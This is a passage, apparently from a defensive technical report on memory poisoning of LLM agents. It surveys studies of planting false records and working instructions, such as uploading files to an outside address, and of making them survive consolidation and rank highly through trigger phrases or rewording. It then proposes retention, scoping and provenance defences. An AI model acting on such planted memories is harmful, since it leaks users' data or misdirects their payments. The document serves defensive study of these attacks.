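Two studies tested whether planted records survive routine maintenance. In one, Hongtao Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack they call *MemPoison*, which is separate from the benchmark of the same name. After planting a record, they ran up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the system consolidated, updated or forgot records. They then asked questions containing a phrase the attacker had chosen in advance. After ten rounds, the attack succeeded 95% or 96% of the time. After 40 rounds, it still succeeded 92% of the time with consolidation,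 95% with updating and 90% with forgetting.

Consolidation did more damage to the agent's ordinary work than to the attack. Between the tenth and fortieth rounds, accuracy on clean questions fell from 93% to 81%, while attack success fell by only four percentage points. The researchers blame the summarising model, which can merge related details or add claims that the records don't support.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied memories that are truncated to keep only the most recent text. Ordinary planted text disappeared once enough new material had arrived, but text that got the agent to write it into memory again stayed there throughout more than 20 rounds. A limit on the age or amount of text therefore offers little protection if a fresh copy counts as new.

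The same study shows that condensing experience can stop many attacks. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored its own reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. The 92% that survived consolidation in the other study doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Hongtao Wang and colleagues designed their attacks specifically to survive memory processing. Summarising removes some planted text, but a designer can't rely on it against an attacker who has prepared for it. Neither study ran long enough to test an expiry period of weeks or months.

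### Safer retention rules

The simplest protection against a clock that restarts is a fixed expiry date, counted from the day the system first writes the record. The length can depend on the source. The office assistant might keep the user's own statements for a year and claims from outside emails for a week. A false preference that survives the initial tidy-up would then misdirect two invoices on average, instead of eight under the four-week rule. The assistant would also forget true facts from emails, such as a supplier's new phone number, but it could usually find the email again.

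Expiry dates can also depend on the kind of information. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a system that estimates how quickly each memory will go out of date and ages it accordingly. This improved answers about facts that change over time, but the advantage reversed on tasks that involved consolidating facts. The estimate is also a security weakness because it depends on content that an attacker may have written, such as an email describing a new address as permanent. A cautious design would let the estimate shorten the expiry period set for the source but never extend it.

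Retrieval alone shouldn't renew a record. Renewal should require new evidence from outside memory, such as the user repeating the preference or the accounting system showing the same address. Copilot's check of memories against the code is one example. *ElephantBroker* (2026) takes a weaker approach, in which use can change a record's priority by at most 5% per maintenance cycle. The stated aim of this limit is to prevent oscillation, not attacks. If the increases compound, the priority of a record that is always in use could still double in about 15 cycles.

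Copies and summaries need the same restriction, or each one will start a new expiry period. A derived record should inherit the earliest expiry date among the records it came from, which requires the system to keep track of them. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) does this with a memory manager that, when it updates a summary, keeps the links to the old version's evidence and adds links to the new evidence. However, if the assistant merges the user's preference for PDFs with an address from an email, the preference will expire after a week, as the address does. It is therefore better not to merge records from sources with different expiry periods.

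Keeping the original records beside the summaries makes it possible to correct a summary later. Lam and colleagues illustrate why this is needed with the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary records that the user likes spicy food, the next that the user loves very spicy food, and the assistant eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. Their design keeps an editable memory for everyday use and an unchangeable log of what the agent originally saw. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the error after T summaries can grow to T × ε. Checking the memory against the log every N summaries limits the error to about N × ε, if each check removes nearly all the accumulated error.

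Other designs check a summary before accepting it. *MEMOIR* (2026) replaces a group of records with a merged one only if it passes three tests. A panel of LLM judges must vote, by at least 60%, that nothing was lost, at least 45% of the meaningful words must survive, and the merged record must be at least 10% shorter than the originals. If the records conflict, the merged version must keep both statements with their dates or conditions. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks whether an update includes the important new information, preserves the old, and adds only what the evidence supports.

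These checks can catch a summary that drops "according to an unknown sender", but they can't detect whether the sender lied. The log contains the attacker's exact words, so ordinary searches should exclude it. Links from harmless facts shouldn't bring it into the context either, which happened in MemoryDojo's test of Memora. Keeping originals also adds to the work of cleaning up after an attack, because traces of a single deleted record can remain in logs, summaries and search indexes, as Lin and colleagues note.

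## Loading all of memory or searching it for each task

Once a poisoned record has survived merging, ageing and deletion, its effect depends on whether the system loads all of memory into every session or picks a few records for each task. This choice sets r in the formula and largely determines whether the record affects only the tasks it concerns or the agent's other work too.

### Three designs under the same attack

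Memory can be always loaded, as in Hermes and Letta's core memory, or retrieved by top-k similarity search. In a third design, a separate language model reads the request and the stored records and passes on only the records it classifies as useful.

*Hidden in Memory*, from May 2026, compares all three. In its attack, a user asks an assistant about a document containing text that an attacker added, which is meant to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. These memories were either personal facts or opinions, such as liking a certain brand, or working instructions, such as backing up finished files to an outside address. The researchers tried 700 of them on six models. They then tested 400 in new sessions without the document, half of them with a related task and half with an unrelated one. They tested the personal facts and opinions in conversations of three to six turns,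 and the working instructions in a simulated OpenClaw workspace with files and tools.

In the table, "written" is the write rate when the model controlled its own memory tool, and "acted on" is the uptake rate.

| Model | Facts: written | Facts: acted on, related / unrelated | Instructions: written | Instructions: acted on, related / unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% / 0% | 97.0% | 83% / 14% |
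| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% / 0% | 91.5% | 79% / 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% / 2% | 6.5% | 60% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% / 5% | 67.0% | 89% / 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% / 5% | 81.0% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% / 6% | 88.5% | 80% / 11% |

Write rates were generally lower when a separate model wrote the memories, because the false claim first had to appear in the assistant's reply. Warnings in the system prompt also lowered them, but unevenly. An optimised warning cut GPT-5.4's write rate for facts from 99% to zero. On Kimi K2.6 it cut the rate to 6%, but a payload tuned against the warning raised it back to 65%.

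The later stages depended mostly on whether the task was related to the record. A false preference can easily pass for useful background when the user asks about the same subject, but is less relevant to other tasks. Working instructions carried over to unrelated tasks more often than facts did, probably because many of them fit almost any task. An instruction to upload finished files to an outside address, for example, can be followed whatever the files contain. Across related and unrelated tasks combined, instructions that would leak data had the highest uptake on every model, between 44% and 67%.

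### How often each design retrieves the record

The next table gives the range of retrieval rates over the six models, counting only records that are already in memory.

| Design | Facts, related | Facts, unrelated | Instructions, related | Instructions, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything loaded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Similarity search, k = 15 | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
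| Similarity search, k = 5 | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |
| Separate selecting model | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |

All three designs nearly always retrieved the poisoned record for related tasks, so the choice matters mainly for unrelated ones. A similarity search that returned five records instead of 15 kept poisoned facts out of unrelated tasks about as well as the selecting model did. But the same five-record search still returned the poisoned working instruction for 98% or 99% of unrelated tasks, nearly as often as loading all of memory.

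*Hidden in Memory* attributes this to planted working instructions being close in meaning to the requests an agent receives. The other records may also have contributed. Each search covered 40 to 60 memories, and the harmless ones were general memories about users. If few of them concerned work, a planted instruction would be among the five closest records for almost any work request, even if it matched poorly. An established office assistant would probably have many genuine procedures in memory competing for those five places, so its rate may be lower than 98%.

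The selecting model can return nothing when no memory fits, whereas top-k retrieval always returns something. But the comparison slightly favours the selecting model, because it chose from a smaller set of memories. The study also includes a step that rewords planted records to rank higher in a similarity search, but no equivalent step aimed at the selecting model. An attacker who expected a selecting model might do better against it.

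### What loading everything adds

Suppose the office assistant runs on GPT-5.4 and has a poisoned working instruction in memory. Of its next 100 sessions, 10 are related to the instruction and 90 are not. With a selecting model, the expected number of affected sessions is:

10 × 0.98 × 0.83 + 90 × 0.13 × 0.14 = 8.1 + 1.6 ≈ 10

If the assistant loads everything, both retrieval rates become 1:

10 × 0.83 + 90 × 0.14 = 8.3 + 12.6 ≈ 21

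Loading everything therefore roughly doubles the effect of the poisoning, and nearly all of the increase comes from unrelated sessions. A similarity search with k = 5 would also affect about 21 sessions.

The factor depends on what share of sessions are related to the record. If half were related, loading everything would raise the number of affected sessions only from 42 to 49. If just one in 100 were related, the number would rise from about 3 to 15. Always loading memory therefore adds more affected sessions for a general-purpose assistant than for one that only sends invoices.

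This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to act on the record whether a selecting model chose it or the system loaded it automatically. An appendix to *Hidden in Memory* provides a check by following the same attacks from the document to the final action on five of the models. On unrelated tasks, GPT-5.4 acted on 27.3% of the planted instructions that the selecting model passed on (3 of 11), compared with 13.9% of those in a fully loaded memory. The first sample is small, but the gap is similar across all five models combined, at 13 of 55 (24%) compared with 39 of 314 (12%).

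The assumption is therefore probably wrong for unrelated tasks, and it makes selection look somewhat safer than it is. A selecting model passes on a record when it seems to suit the task, which is also when the agent is most likely to act on it. Selection kept the stored instructions out of the context in 82% of unrelated tasks but prevented only two thirds of the harmful actions. Using the figures from this appendix, the office assistant would have about 11 affected sessions with selection and still 21 without it.

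The same appendix gives end-to-end rates, which count every attempt, including those that left no record in memory. When a model did the selecting, attacks for related tasks succeeded 41% to 74% of the time with facts and 3% to 66% with working instructions. The 3% is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored only three of the 100 instructions and then acted on all three. For unrelated tasks, the rates were at most 1% with facts and 5% with instructions.

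For working instructions, attacks across the five models succeeded in 257 of 500 related tasks when a model selected which memories to load, and in 254 when everything was loaded. In unrelated tasks, they succeeded 13 times with selection and 39 times without it. Selection therefore gives almost no protection in related tasks, which matter most to an attacker, but it cuts successful attacks in unrelated tasks by two thirds.

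The researchers estimated end-to-end success for the similarity search rather than measuring it. They multiplied the search's retrieval rate by the uptake rate for records that the selecting model had chosen, which gives up to 27.5% for unrelated tasks. That estimate is probably too high, because the search returned the stored instruction for every unrelated task in this test, as loading everything would. Uptake was probably closer to the rate with everything loaded, and end-to-end success closer to 10%.

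### Why designers load memory anyway

The main argument for always-loaded memory is reliability. In the tests above, the selecting model failed to return the relevant record for 2% to 10% of related tasks, and it would presumably miss a user's genuine instructions about as often. It would miss general rules much more often. If the user tells the office assistant never to contact customers on Sundays, the rule must also apply to the request "chase the late payers", which mentions neither Sundays nor contact. A selector that fails to return a planted instruction for most tasks that seem unrelated to it may also fail to return this rule.

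OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* similarly advises users to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because it doesn't remember every detail of past chats. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI reported that its newer memory recalled facts correctly 82.8% of the time in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025, which means it still failed to recall about one fact in six correctly.

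But loading a record doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the memory guide for the coding agent Claude Code, recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because longer files take up more context and the model follows them less reliably. To block actions that must never happen, it recommends a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

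Always-loaded memory is also simple. It needs no embedding model, no index and no model to select records, and a developer investigating an odd action knows which records were in the agent's context.

A user can read all of a short memory, whether the agent loads the whole file or only searches it. A false invoice address stands out in a one-page list, at least to someone who knows the right one. False entries are harder to spot in a memory that draws on many sources. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary ChatGPT shows of what it remembers may leave out details, and the list of sources under a response may not show everything that shaped it. This is a reason to keep memory stores small and plain.

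### How current products load memory

Claude Code combines the two approaches. At the start of every session, it loads the CLAUDE.md instruction files, which people write, and the beginning of an index of the agent's own notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. Each line of the index stands for one memory, and the details are in separate files that the agent opens when it needs them. Automatic note-taking is on by default, and the notes remain until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

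This hybrid limits how much text enters each session, but a short false claim may still get in, because "Send invoices to this address" fits on one line of an index. A safer index would name only the subject, such as "invoice preferences", so that the claim stays in a file the agent opens when it handles invoices.

*Hidden in Memory* treats ChatGPT as an example of loading all of memory. As of October 2026, however, OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response. Users can still switch back to the older list of saved memories where that option is available.

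OpenAI's coding agent Codex can add memories from earlier threads to later sessions, but the feature is off by default. Another setting stops Codex from creating memories from threads that used web search or outside tools. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams not to rely on memories for rules that must always apply, and to keep those rules in a file they maintain themselves.

### Separate stores for users, projects and tasks

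A designer can also limit which sessions have access to a record. The formula sums over every later session, but a session that can't read the store adds nothing to the total. If the office assistant keeps the firm's billing work and its hiring work in separate stores, a false record in one can't directly affect the other, even if the assistant loads each store in full.

Current products separate memories in several ways. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes three scopes for local memory in its code editor: one for the user across all projects, one for a single project, and one for the current conversation only. Claude Code keeps separate automatic notes for each code repository and doesn't normally load the main conversation's notes into subagents, the helpers it gives parts of a task. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside and outside a project can't draw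 on each other. The user has to choose this setting when creating the project, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* explains, because the default lets memories pass between the project and other chats.

Separating individual tasks is less common. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with computers, where each program has its own protected memory, and finds no deliberate equivalent in the agents it examined, whose tools all share one context. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close to this, but only for whole conversations. They never create or update memories, and the user can choose at the start whether the chat uses existing ones. An assistant could use a session like this to read mail from strangers, though it would save nothing from the useful messages either.

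With narrow scopes, the user may have to state the same preference in every project, and the agent can't apply a lesson from one project to the next. Splitting a store also leaves fewer records that could rank above a poisoned one. A five-record search returns a twelfth of a store of 60 but half of a store of ten. The poisoned record then affects fewer sessions in total, but it may enter a larger share of the sessions within its scope.

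### What a shared store adds

Sharing memory between users raises exposure because more people's sessions can introduce a poisoned record, and more sessions read each one.

Suppose five colleagues each have an office assistant with the settings from the first invoice example, and each receives one hostile email. If the assistants have separate stores, each email misdirects two invoices on average, for an expected total of 10. If they share one store, each email can affect all 200 invoices that the team sends in four weeks. Each email then has a 5% chance of misdirecting any given invoice. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, so the expected total is about 45 invoices. This assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently, and that the larger store doesn't dilute the false records.

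*SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, notes that in a shared store one user's interactions can affect the answers to all later users. It cites MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary queries and got records into shared memory about 98% of the time. In their study of the *MemPoison* attack, Hongtao Wang and colleagues observe that workplace assistants increasingly extract facts from a shared chat channel into a shared memory, so any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence what the assistant tells the others. They add that medical assistants are similar, since several clinicians may later read the record of one conversation with a patient.

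Sharing also has benefits. When one developer's agent discovers a fact about a codebase, sharing it can save everyone else the same work. Shared memory is also easier to clean up. Microsoft says that when an administrator deletes a shared repository fact from Copilot's memory, it disappears for everyone. If the fact were in five private stores, it would have to be deleted from each one.

Copilot limits the risk with two restrictions that GitHub describes: it creates shared facts only in response to actions by people with write access to the repository, and it uses those facts only in that repository. Since May 2026, Copilot has also shown whether an entry will be private or visible to all contributors when it asks for permission to save a memory (GitHub, 2026). Requiring write access doesn't ensure that the content is true, because a trusted developer may ask the agent to read a comment that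 a stranger wrote.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, and granting access across these boundaries only as an explicit exception. It allows planned shared stores, such as product information for all support agents, but advises against sharing by default. The access rules should be enforced outside the agent, so that the database refuses any request the agent makes for the wrong store.

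Separate memory stores don't help if agents can pass records to each other another way. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files. A designer who separates the billing and hiring stores also has to check whether the two assistants share a folder.

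### What belongs in always-loaded memory

Anthropic advises users to keep CLAUDE.md to facts that the agent should hold in every session, and to move long procedures, or rules for one part of a project, into files that load on demand. This is good advice for saving context, but it doesn't account for who supplied each fact. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes an accompanying security rule, under which new memories start as untrusted and the software, not the agent, decides which ones move into the memory that loads automatically. Only structured entries with little authority qualify, which makes this memory less expressive than free text.

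A record should load in every session only if most sessions need it or if it has to apply where a search would be unlikely to find it. The user or the system's owner should also have written or approved its exact wording. The agent may suggest such a record but shouldn't be able to add one. The list of these records should be short enough for its owner to read in a few minutes.

For the office assistant, the rule would work out as follows.

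| Record | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's language and working hours | always loaded | most sessions need them, and an error does little harm |
| "Never contact customers on Sundays" | always loaded, in the user's words | a search could miss it when it matters |
| A customer's invoice address | looked up for invoice tasks only | few sessions need it, and an error is costly |
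| Steps for closing the month's accounts | loaded for that task only | long, and useful once a month |
| A preference that the assistant inferred from an email | never always loaded | the user hasn't approved it |

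## Ranking records and choosing how many to retrieve

A record that isn't always loaded enters the context only if it ranks high enough in a search. The designer decides how the search scores records and how many it returns, and both decisions affect r in the formula. An attacker can't change these settings but can word a record so that it scores well.

### How a search ranks records

Most memory systems rank records by embedding similarity, which is usually the cosine of the angle between the request's embedding q and the record's embedding d:

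similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning. Keyword search instead scores the words the two texts share. The usual method, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, gives less credit for each additional repetition of a word, and adjusts for record length. Embeddings can match "bill" with "invoice", which keyword search misses, but keyword search is good at finding exact names and codes.

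Many systems use both. The simplest combination is a union, which returns the top results of each search. Another is a weighted score:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

The software first rescales both scores for each request so that the best record gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A third method, reciprocal-rank fusion, uses each record's ranks instead of its scores, adding up 1/(60 + rank) over the two searches.

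Suppose the user tells the office assistant to "send the March invoice to Harbour Dental". The table shows four records in the assistant's memory, with invented similarities. The keyword score is a simplified BM25. Each word of the customer's name counts 3 because it is rare, and "send", "March" and "invoice" count 1 each. The weighted score uses α = 0.5.

| Record | Embedding similarity | Keyword score | Weighted score |
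|---|---|---|---|
| False: "Send each month's invoice to the new billing address" | 0.80 | 2 | 0.64 |
| True: "Harbour Dental's invoice contact is its accounts office" | 0.70 | 7 | 0.88 |
| True: "Harbour Dental is closed on Fridays" | 0.50 | 6 | 0.55 |
| True: "The user likes documents as PDFs" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.00 |

The false record has the highest embedding similarity because its wording resembles a request to send an invoice. It comes third in the keyword search and second in the weighted ranking. If the assistant retrieves two records, only the keyword search excludes the false one.

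None of these scores measures whether a record is true. Two records that give different addresses for the same customer use nearly the same words, so they score almost equally. An attacker can also word a record to rank well without seeing the memory. The rewording step in *Hidden in Memory* needed only a set of requests that the user was likely to make.

Top-k retrieval also has no minimum score. If the user asks for a restaurant near the station, the four records might have similarities of 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and a search with k = 2 still returns the first two.

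### When matching either search is enough

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested a union of keyword and embedding search on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that reuses records of past successes. For each request, the agent merged the top three records from BM25 keyword search with the top three from embedding search. The attacker supplied a documentation file containing code, and when the agent ran the code, it built a memory of 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks or uploading files to an outside server, as proven good practice.

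Over 12 everyday requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, an average of four per request, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned. Poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory, so they were about five times as common among the retrieved records as in the memory.

Srivastava and He argue that the union strengthened the attack because a poisoned record needs to match a request in only one of the two searches. A union can't return fewer poisoned records than either search alone, but they didn't run the searches separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much the union added. They also wrote the poisoned records and the 12 requests themselves, and they counted retrievals rather than harmful actions. The attack works only if the agent runs code it finds in documents, which many assistants would not do.

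### Whether keyword search helps

A weighted score can have the opposite effect to a union, because it lowers the rank of a record that does well in only one search. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack used two planted documents tuned to the embedding model. Both documents reached the top five, the paper's criterion for successful retrieval, in 38% of attacks when the ranking used embeddings alone and in none when it also used BM25.

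The protection was weaker against an attacker who expected it. When Thornton tuned the documents to both searches, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded, though in a smaller sample of 2,000 posts. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, adding keywords made no difference, and both documents came up in all 25 attacks. Thornton counts these 25 attacks as failures because the planted documents also came up for harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice. An attacker who wants a false invoice address to affect as many tasks as possible might accept that risk.

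In one test, adding keyword search to memory retrieval made the agent give the attacker's answer more often. Gao and colleagues ran the cases in their *MemPoison* benchmark on Mem0 with embeddings alone and with embeddings and BM25 combined by reciprocal-rank fusion. Both versions returned three records. The table shows the overall rates of attacker answers, which combine the published results for the three difficulty levels, weighted by the number of cases in each.

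| Records in memory | Qwen3-32B, embeddings only | Qwen3-32B, with keywords | GPT-5, embeddings only | GPT-5, with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 63% | 39% | 68% |
| 200 | 28% | 52% | 30% | 55% |
| 500 | 21% | 39% | 21% | 43% |

With 500 records, corruption was about 21% when ranking by embeddings alone and roughly twice that when keywords were added. Embeddings alone also gave better accuracy in all six comparisons without an attacker.

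The two results probably differ because the planted texts were different. Thornton tuned his main set of documents to the embedding model, which made them stand out less in a keyword search. The benchmark's poisoned records are plainly worded updates about things the later request is likely to name, so they may well match its keywords.

Two other studies of document search suggest that wording matters. In *RAGuard* (2026), an LLM rewrote documents to change their meaning but keep most of their keywords. Attacks on BM25 never succeeded when 5% to 20% of the collection was poisoned, while those on ordinary embedding searches succeeded 3% to 10% of the time. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that an embedding search always returned planted text that repeated the user's question. In a combined search, repeating two random words from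 a long question was enough to get planted text into the results 39.5% of the time.

Neither search is generally safer, because a designer can't know in advance how an attacker will word a record. It makes sense to test each ranking method on the assistant's own memory, planting some records that imitate likely requests and others that only share names with those requests.

### Whether a large memory dilutes the poison

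In Mem0, increasing the memory from 50 to 500 records reduced corruption by 36% to 46%, depending on the model and search. If the search had picked three records at random, the chance of retrieving a particular one would have fallen by 90%.

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on MemGPT, another memory system. Corruption with 500 records was still between 38.61% and 44.42% across MemGPT and the keyword version of Mem0. Accuracy without an attacker also fell by 1 to 8 percentage points as memory grew, because dilution affects useful records too.

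When retrieval used only embeddings, dilution worked best against attacks that need several records at once. On GPT-5, the success rate of false claims spread over several fragments fell from 38% to 8% as memory grew, while the rate for dormant records fell only from 51% to 32%. A search that returns three records must return all the necessary fragments together, whereas a dormant record needs only one of those three places. When keywords were added, this difference disappeared, and both rates on GPT-5 fell by about 36%. Keyword matches may have kept the fragments together near the top of the ranking.

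Only about a tenth of the added records came from the same domain as the test case, and the researchers left out any that closely resembled it, so poisoned records faced little competition on their own subject. That competition matters more than the size of the memory. If each of the n records in memory has a probability p of outranking the poisoned one for a given request, then on average n × p records will outrank it.

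- If the false record is only loosely related to the request, p might be 1%. In a memory of 5,000, about 50 records outrank it, and a search for the top five almost never returns it.
- If it is about invoice addresses and the request is to send an invoice, p might be one in 10,000. On average, only half a record outranks it, so the search nearly always returns it. Doubling the memory to 10,000 raises that average to one, which makes almost no difference.

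Hongtao Wang and colleagues demonstrated the second situation with their *MemPoison* attack. They put one poisoned record in a memory of 1,000 to 7,000 harmless ones. When a request contained a phrase the attacker had chosen in advance, the poisoned record ranked first more than 95% of the time at every memory size tested. With 8,000 harmless records, two poisoned ones were enough for one of them to rank first every time.

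The phrase strongly influences the embedding of any text that contains it. Texts with the phrase are close together and far from everything else, so extra harmless records don't get in between. In tests with 2,000 harmless records, the same false information without the phrase never ranked first. But the phrase has to appear in the later request, so the attacker must either place it in a document the user asks about or guess words the user is likely to use.

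Hongtao Wang and colleagues found that embedding models tended to be easier to attack if they gave high similarities even to unrelated texts. A phrase tuned to one model usually worked on others too, so keeping the model's name secret offers limited protection. The researchers didn't test searches that also use keywords, and they note that the attack may transfer less well to those.

A few relevant true records can protect an agent better than thousands of unrelated ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about medical records. The attacker, an ordinary user of the shared memory, tried to make the agent return a different patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty and 7% when it already held six correct records, two of them about the patient in question.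 The researchers expect the attack to be very hard in a real system with millions of records, but their test used one question and ranked records by how many letters differed. A confirmed invoice address for each customer would probably protect the office assistant more than years of unrelated notes.

### Choosing how many records to retrieve

If all P poisoned records in memory rank above the clean ones, increasing the number of records retrieved, k, adds only poisoned records until k reaches P, and only clean records after that. The poisoned share of the results is therefore 100% up to k = P and P/k beyond it. With five poisoned records, all the results are poisoned at k = 3 or k = 5, half at k = 10, and a quarter at k = 20.

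Hongtao Wang and colleagues tested this with five poisoned records in memory. The simpler attacks in their comparison succeeded most often at around k = 5 and less often at higher values, apparently because the agent began to rely on the clean records. Their own attack succeeded every time at every value of k, despite the additional clean records. *MemVenom* (2026), which attacks the memories of web-browsing agents, also found that its poisoned record stayed near the top of the ranking when the attacker's trigger was present, where lowering k does little to exclude it.

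Sunil and colleagues measured the range where attack success rises with k, the number of records retrieved. With correct records already in memory, raising k from 3 to 5 and then 10 increased attack success on GPT-4o-mini from 6% to 20% and then 38%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0% to 13% and then 27%. Memory started with six correct records and the attacker sent four hostile requests, so retrieving ten records returned nearly everything. The step from 5 to 10 therefore in effect compares retrieving some of memory with always loading all of it, and no clean records were left that could have lowered the rate.

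In the *MemPoison* benchmark, corruption also increased with k, especially for false claims spread over several fragments. Without an attacker, accuracy was very low when the agent retrieved nothing, but it levelled off at one record. Retrieving more than one record therefore added risk without making the agent more useful. But many real tasks need more than one record. To prepare an invoice, the office assistant may need an address, a payment term and a file format.

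The tests support using the smallest k at which the agent still does its ordinary work well, which a team can find by lowering k on typical tasks until mistakes appear. Raising k so that clean records outweigh poisoned ones is risky because it works only if memory contains true records on the same subject and the model uses them. The office assistant's memory has a false address and no true one, so the additional records would be about other things.

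### Other ways to reach a high rank

Some systems also take into account how recent a record is, how important it seems, or how often the agent has used it. They do this because the most similar record may be out of date or trivial. A simple version adds the scores together:

score = similarity + recency + importance

Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. The customer's real address, saved in January, has a similarity of 0.80, a recency of 0.30 and an importance of 0.50, for a total of 1.60. A false address saved yesterday has a similarity of 0.70 but a recency of 0.95. If the email described the change as urgent and permanent, a model might rate its importance at 0.90. Its total is then 2.55, so it outranks the real address.

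The attacker influences both extra scores through the email's timing and wording, respectively. A score for use adds a feedback loop, because each retrieval makes the next more likely. Recency can also help the user, since a correction made today will outrank last month's false address, but a second hostile email tomorrow would outrank the correction.

These effects follow from the formula, but none of the ranking experiments above varied recency, importance or use. The closest measurements concern other stages. Hongtao Wang and colleagues suggest that their planted record survived forgetting because an attacker can present a record as important, but they didn't compare records with and without such wording. Sunil and colleagues tested the related idea of trust scores and found that their system, when using Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave 54 poisoned records a perfect score. Ranking by that score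 would have favoured those records over any honest record with a lower one.

A cautious design uses these extra scores only to choose between records from equally reliable sources. It also bases importance scores on the kind of information, such as a payment detail or a font preference, not on how emphatically the information is described as important.

### Safer ways to select records

A minimum score is the simplest improvement on plain top-k retrieval, because it lets the search return nothing. A minimum of 0.3 would have kept all four of the office assistant's records out of the restaurant request. It would not have kept the false address out of the invoice request, because that record had the highest similarity there. A minimum score confines the damage to related tasks, much as a separate selecting model does.

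The cutoff has to apply to the original scores, before the system rescales or combines them. Rescaling gives the best record a score of 1 even if it is a poor match, and reciprocal-rank fusion uses only the order of the results. The right cutoff also depends on the embedding model, since a similarity of 0.6 may be high for one model and typical of unrelated texts for another. A team can set the cutoff by comparing the scores of useful and unrelated records on past requests, and should repeat this whenever it changes the model. A cutoff that is too high excludes true records that a user worded unusually.

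A second measure is to limit how many retrieved records may come from one source. If an email left five false records in memory, a limit of one per email would let only one into the context. The limit would also stop an attack that splits a claim into fragments within one email, but not one that splits it across several emails. The agent's own notes about invoices it sent to the false address should count towards the original email's limit, or copies of the false claim would bypass it. The drawback is that the limit could exclude facts the assistant needs for a task when several of them come from one long customer message.

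Diversity rules try to avoid filling the context with near-identical records. A common rule, maximal marginal relevance, picks the most relevant record first and then chooses each further record by this score:

score = λ × similarity to the request − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a record already chosen

Penalising similarity to records already picked removes redundant copies, but it may also exclude a true record that contradicts a false one. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the search has already picked the false record about Harbour Dental's invoice. The true invoice contact has a similarity of 0.70 to the request and, because it covers the same subject, 0.85 to the false record. It scores 0.35 − 0.425 = −0.075. The note about closing on Fridays has similarities of 0.50 and 0.30, so it scores 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 and is picked second. The agent would see the false address without the record that contradicts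 it. A safer rule merges only records that agree and keeps those that give different values for the same thing.

This requires a check for contradictions, which works better if the system retrieves more records than it passes to the model. It might fetch 20 candidates, check them for conflicts, and pass on only three. If two candidates give different addresses for Harbour Dental, the system should not choose between them by rank, date or majority, since an attacker can influence all three. It can instead look up the address in the accounting system or ask the user. Hongtao Wang and colleagues likewise recommend comparing retrieved records with trusted context before using them, but they consider doing so without slowing the agent down or making it less useful an open problem.

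Srivastava and He propose a different check, which they didn't test. It lowers a record's rank if the plan it contains looks unsafe, such as one that skips validation. That might catch the shortcuts in their own attack, but a false invoice address looks just like a real one. A check for contradictions would also miss a false address if it is the only one in memory. The assistant should therefore look up payment details in the accounting system every time, even when its memory contains no conflict.

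## Recording where each memory came from and limiting what it may do

Content filters and searches can't reliably distinguish a false invoice address from a real one, but the false one came from a stranger's email and the real one came from the user. *Provenance* is stored information about where a record came from and what it was derived from. It lets software limit how a record is used without deciding whether the record is true. The office assistant could then tell the user that an email mentions a new address, but couldn't send an invoice there.

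Few memory systems support this yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents track evidence, describes memory provenance as underdeveloped. It argues that a memory from the user should be trusted differently from one that came from a tool, a web page or the agent's own reflections.

### Labelling each record as the agent writes it

The software that delivers the text should write the label, not the model that reads it. An email connector can record that a message came from outside the firm, regardless of the message's content. If the model wrote the label, an attacker could add "confirmed by the user" to the email, and the model might copy that into the label.

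*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called PPMF, in which the model writes a record's content and the platform uses its own logs to fill in the source, trust level and history of changes. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The platform labels the claim in the invoice email "external" and the user's remark about preferring PDFs "user history". An address becomes "user-confirmed" only when the user approves it on screen.

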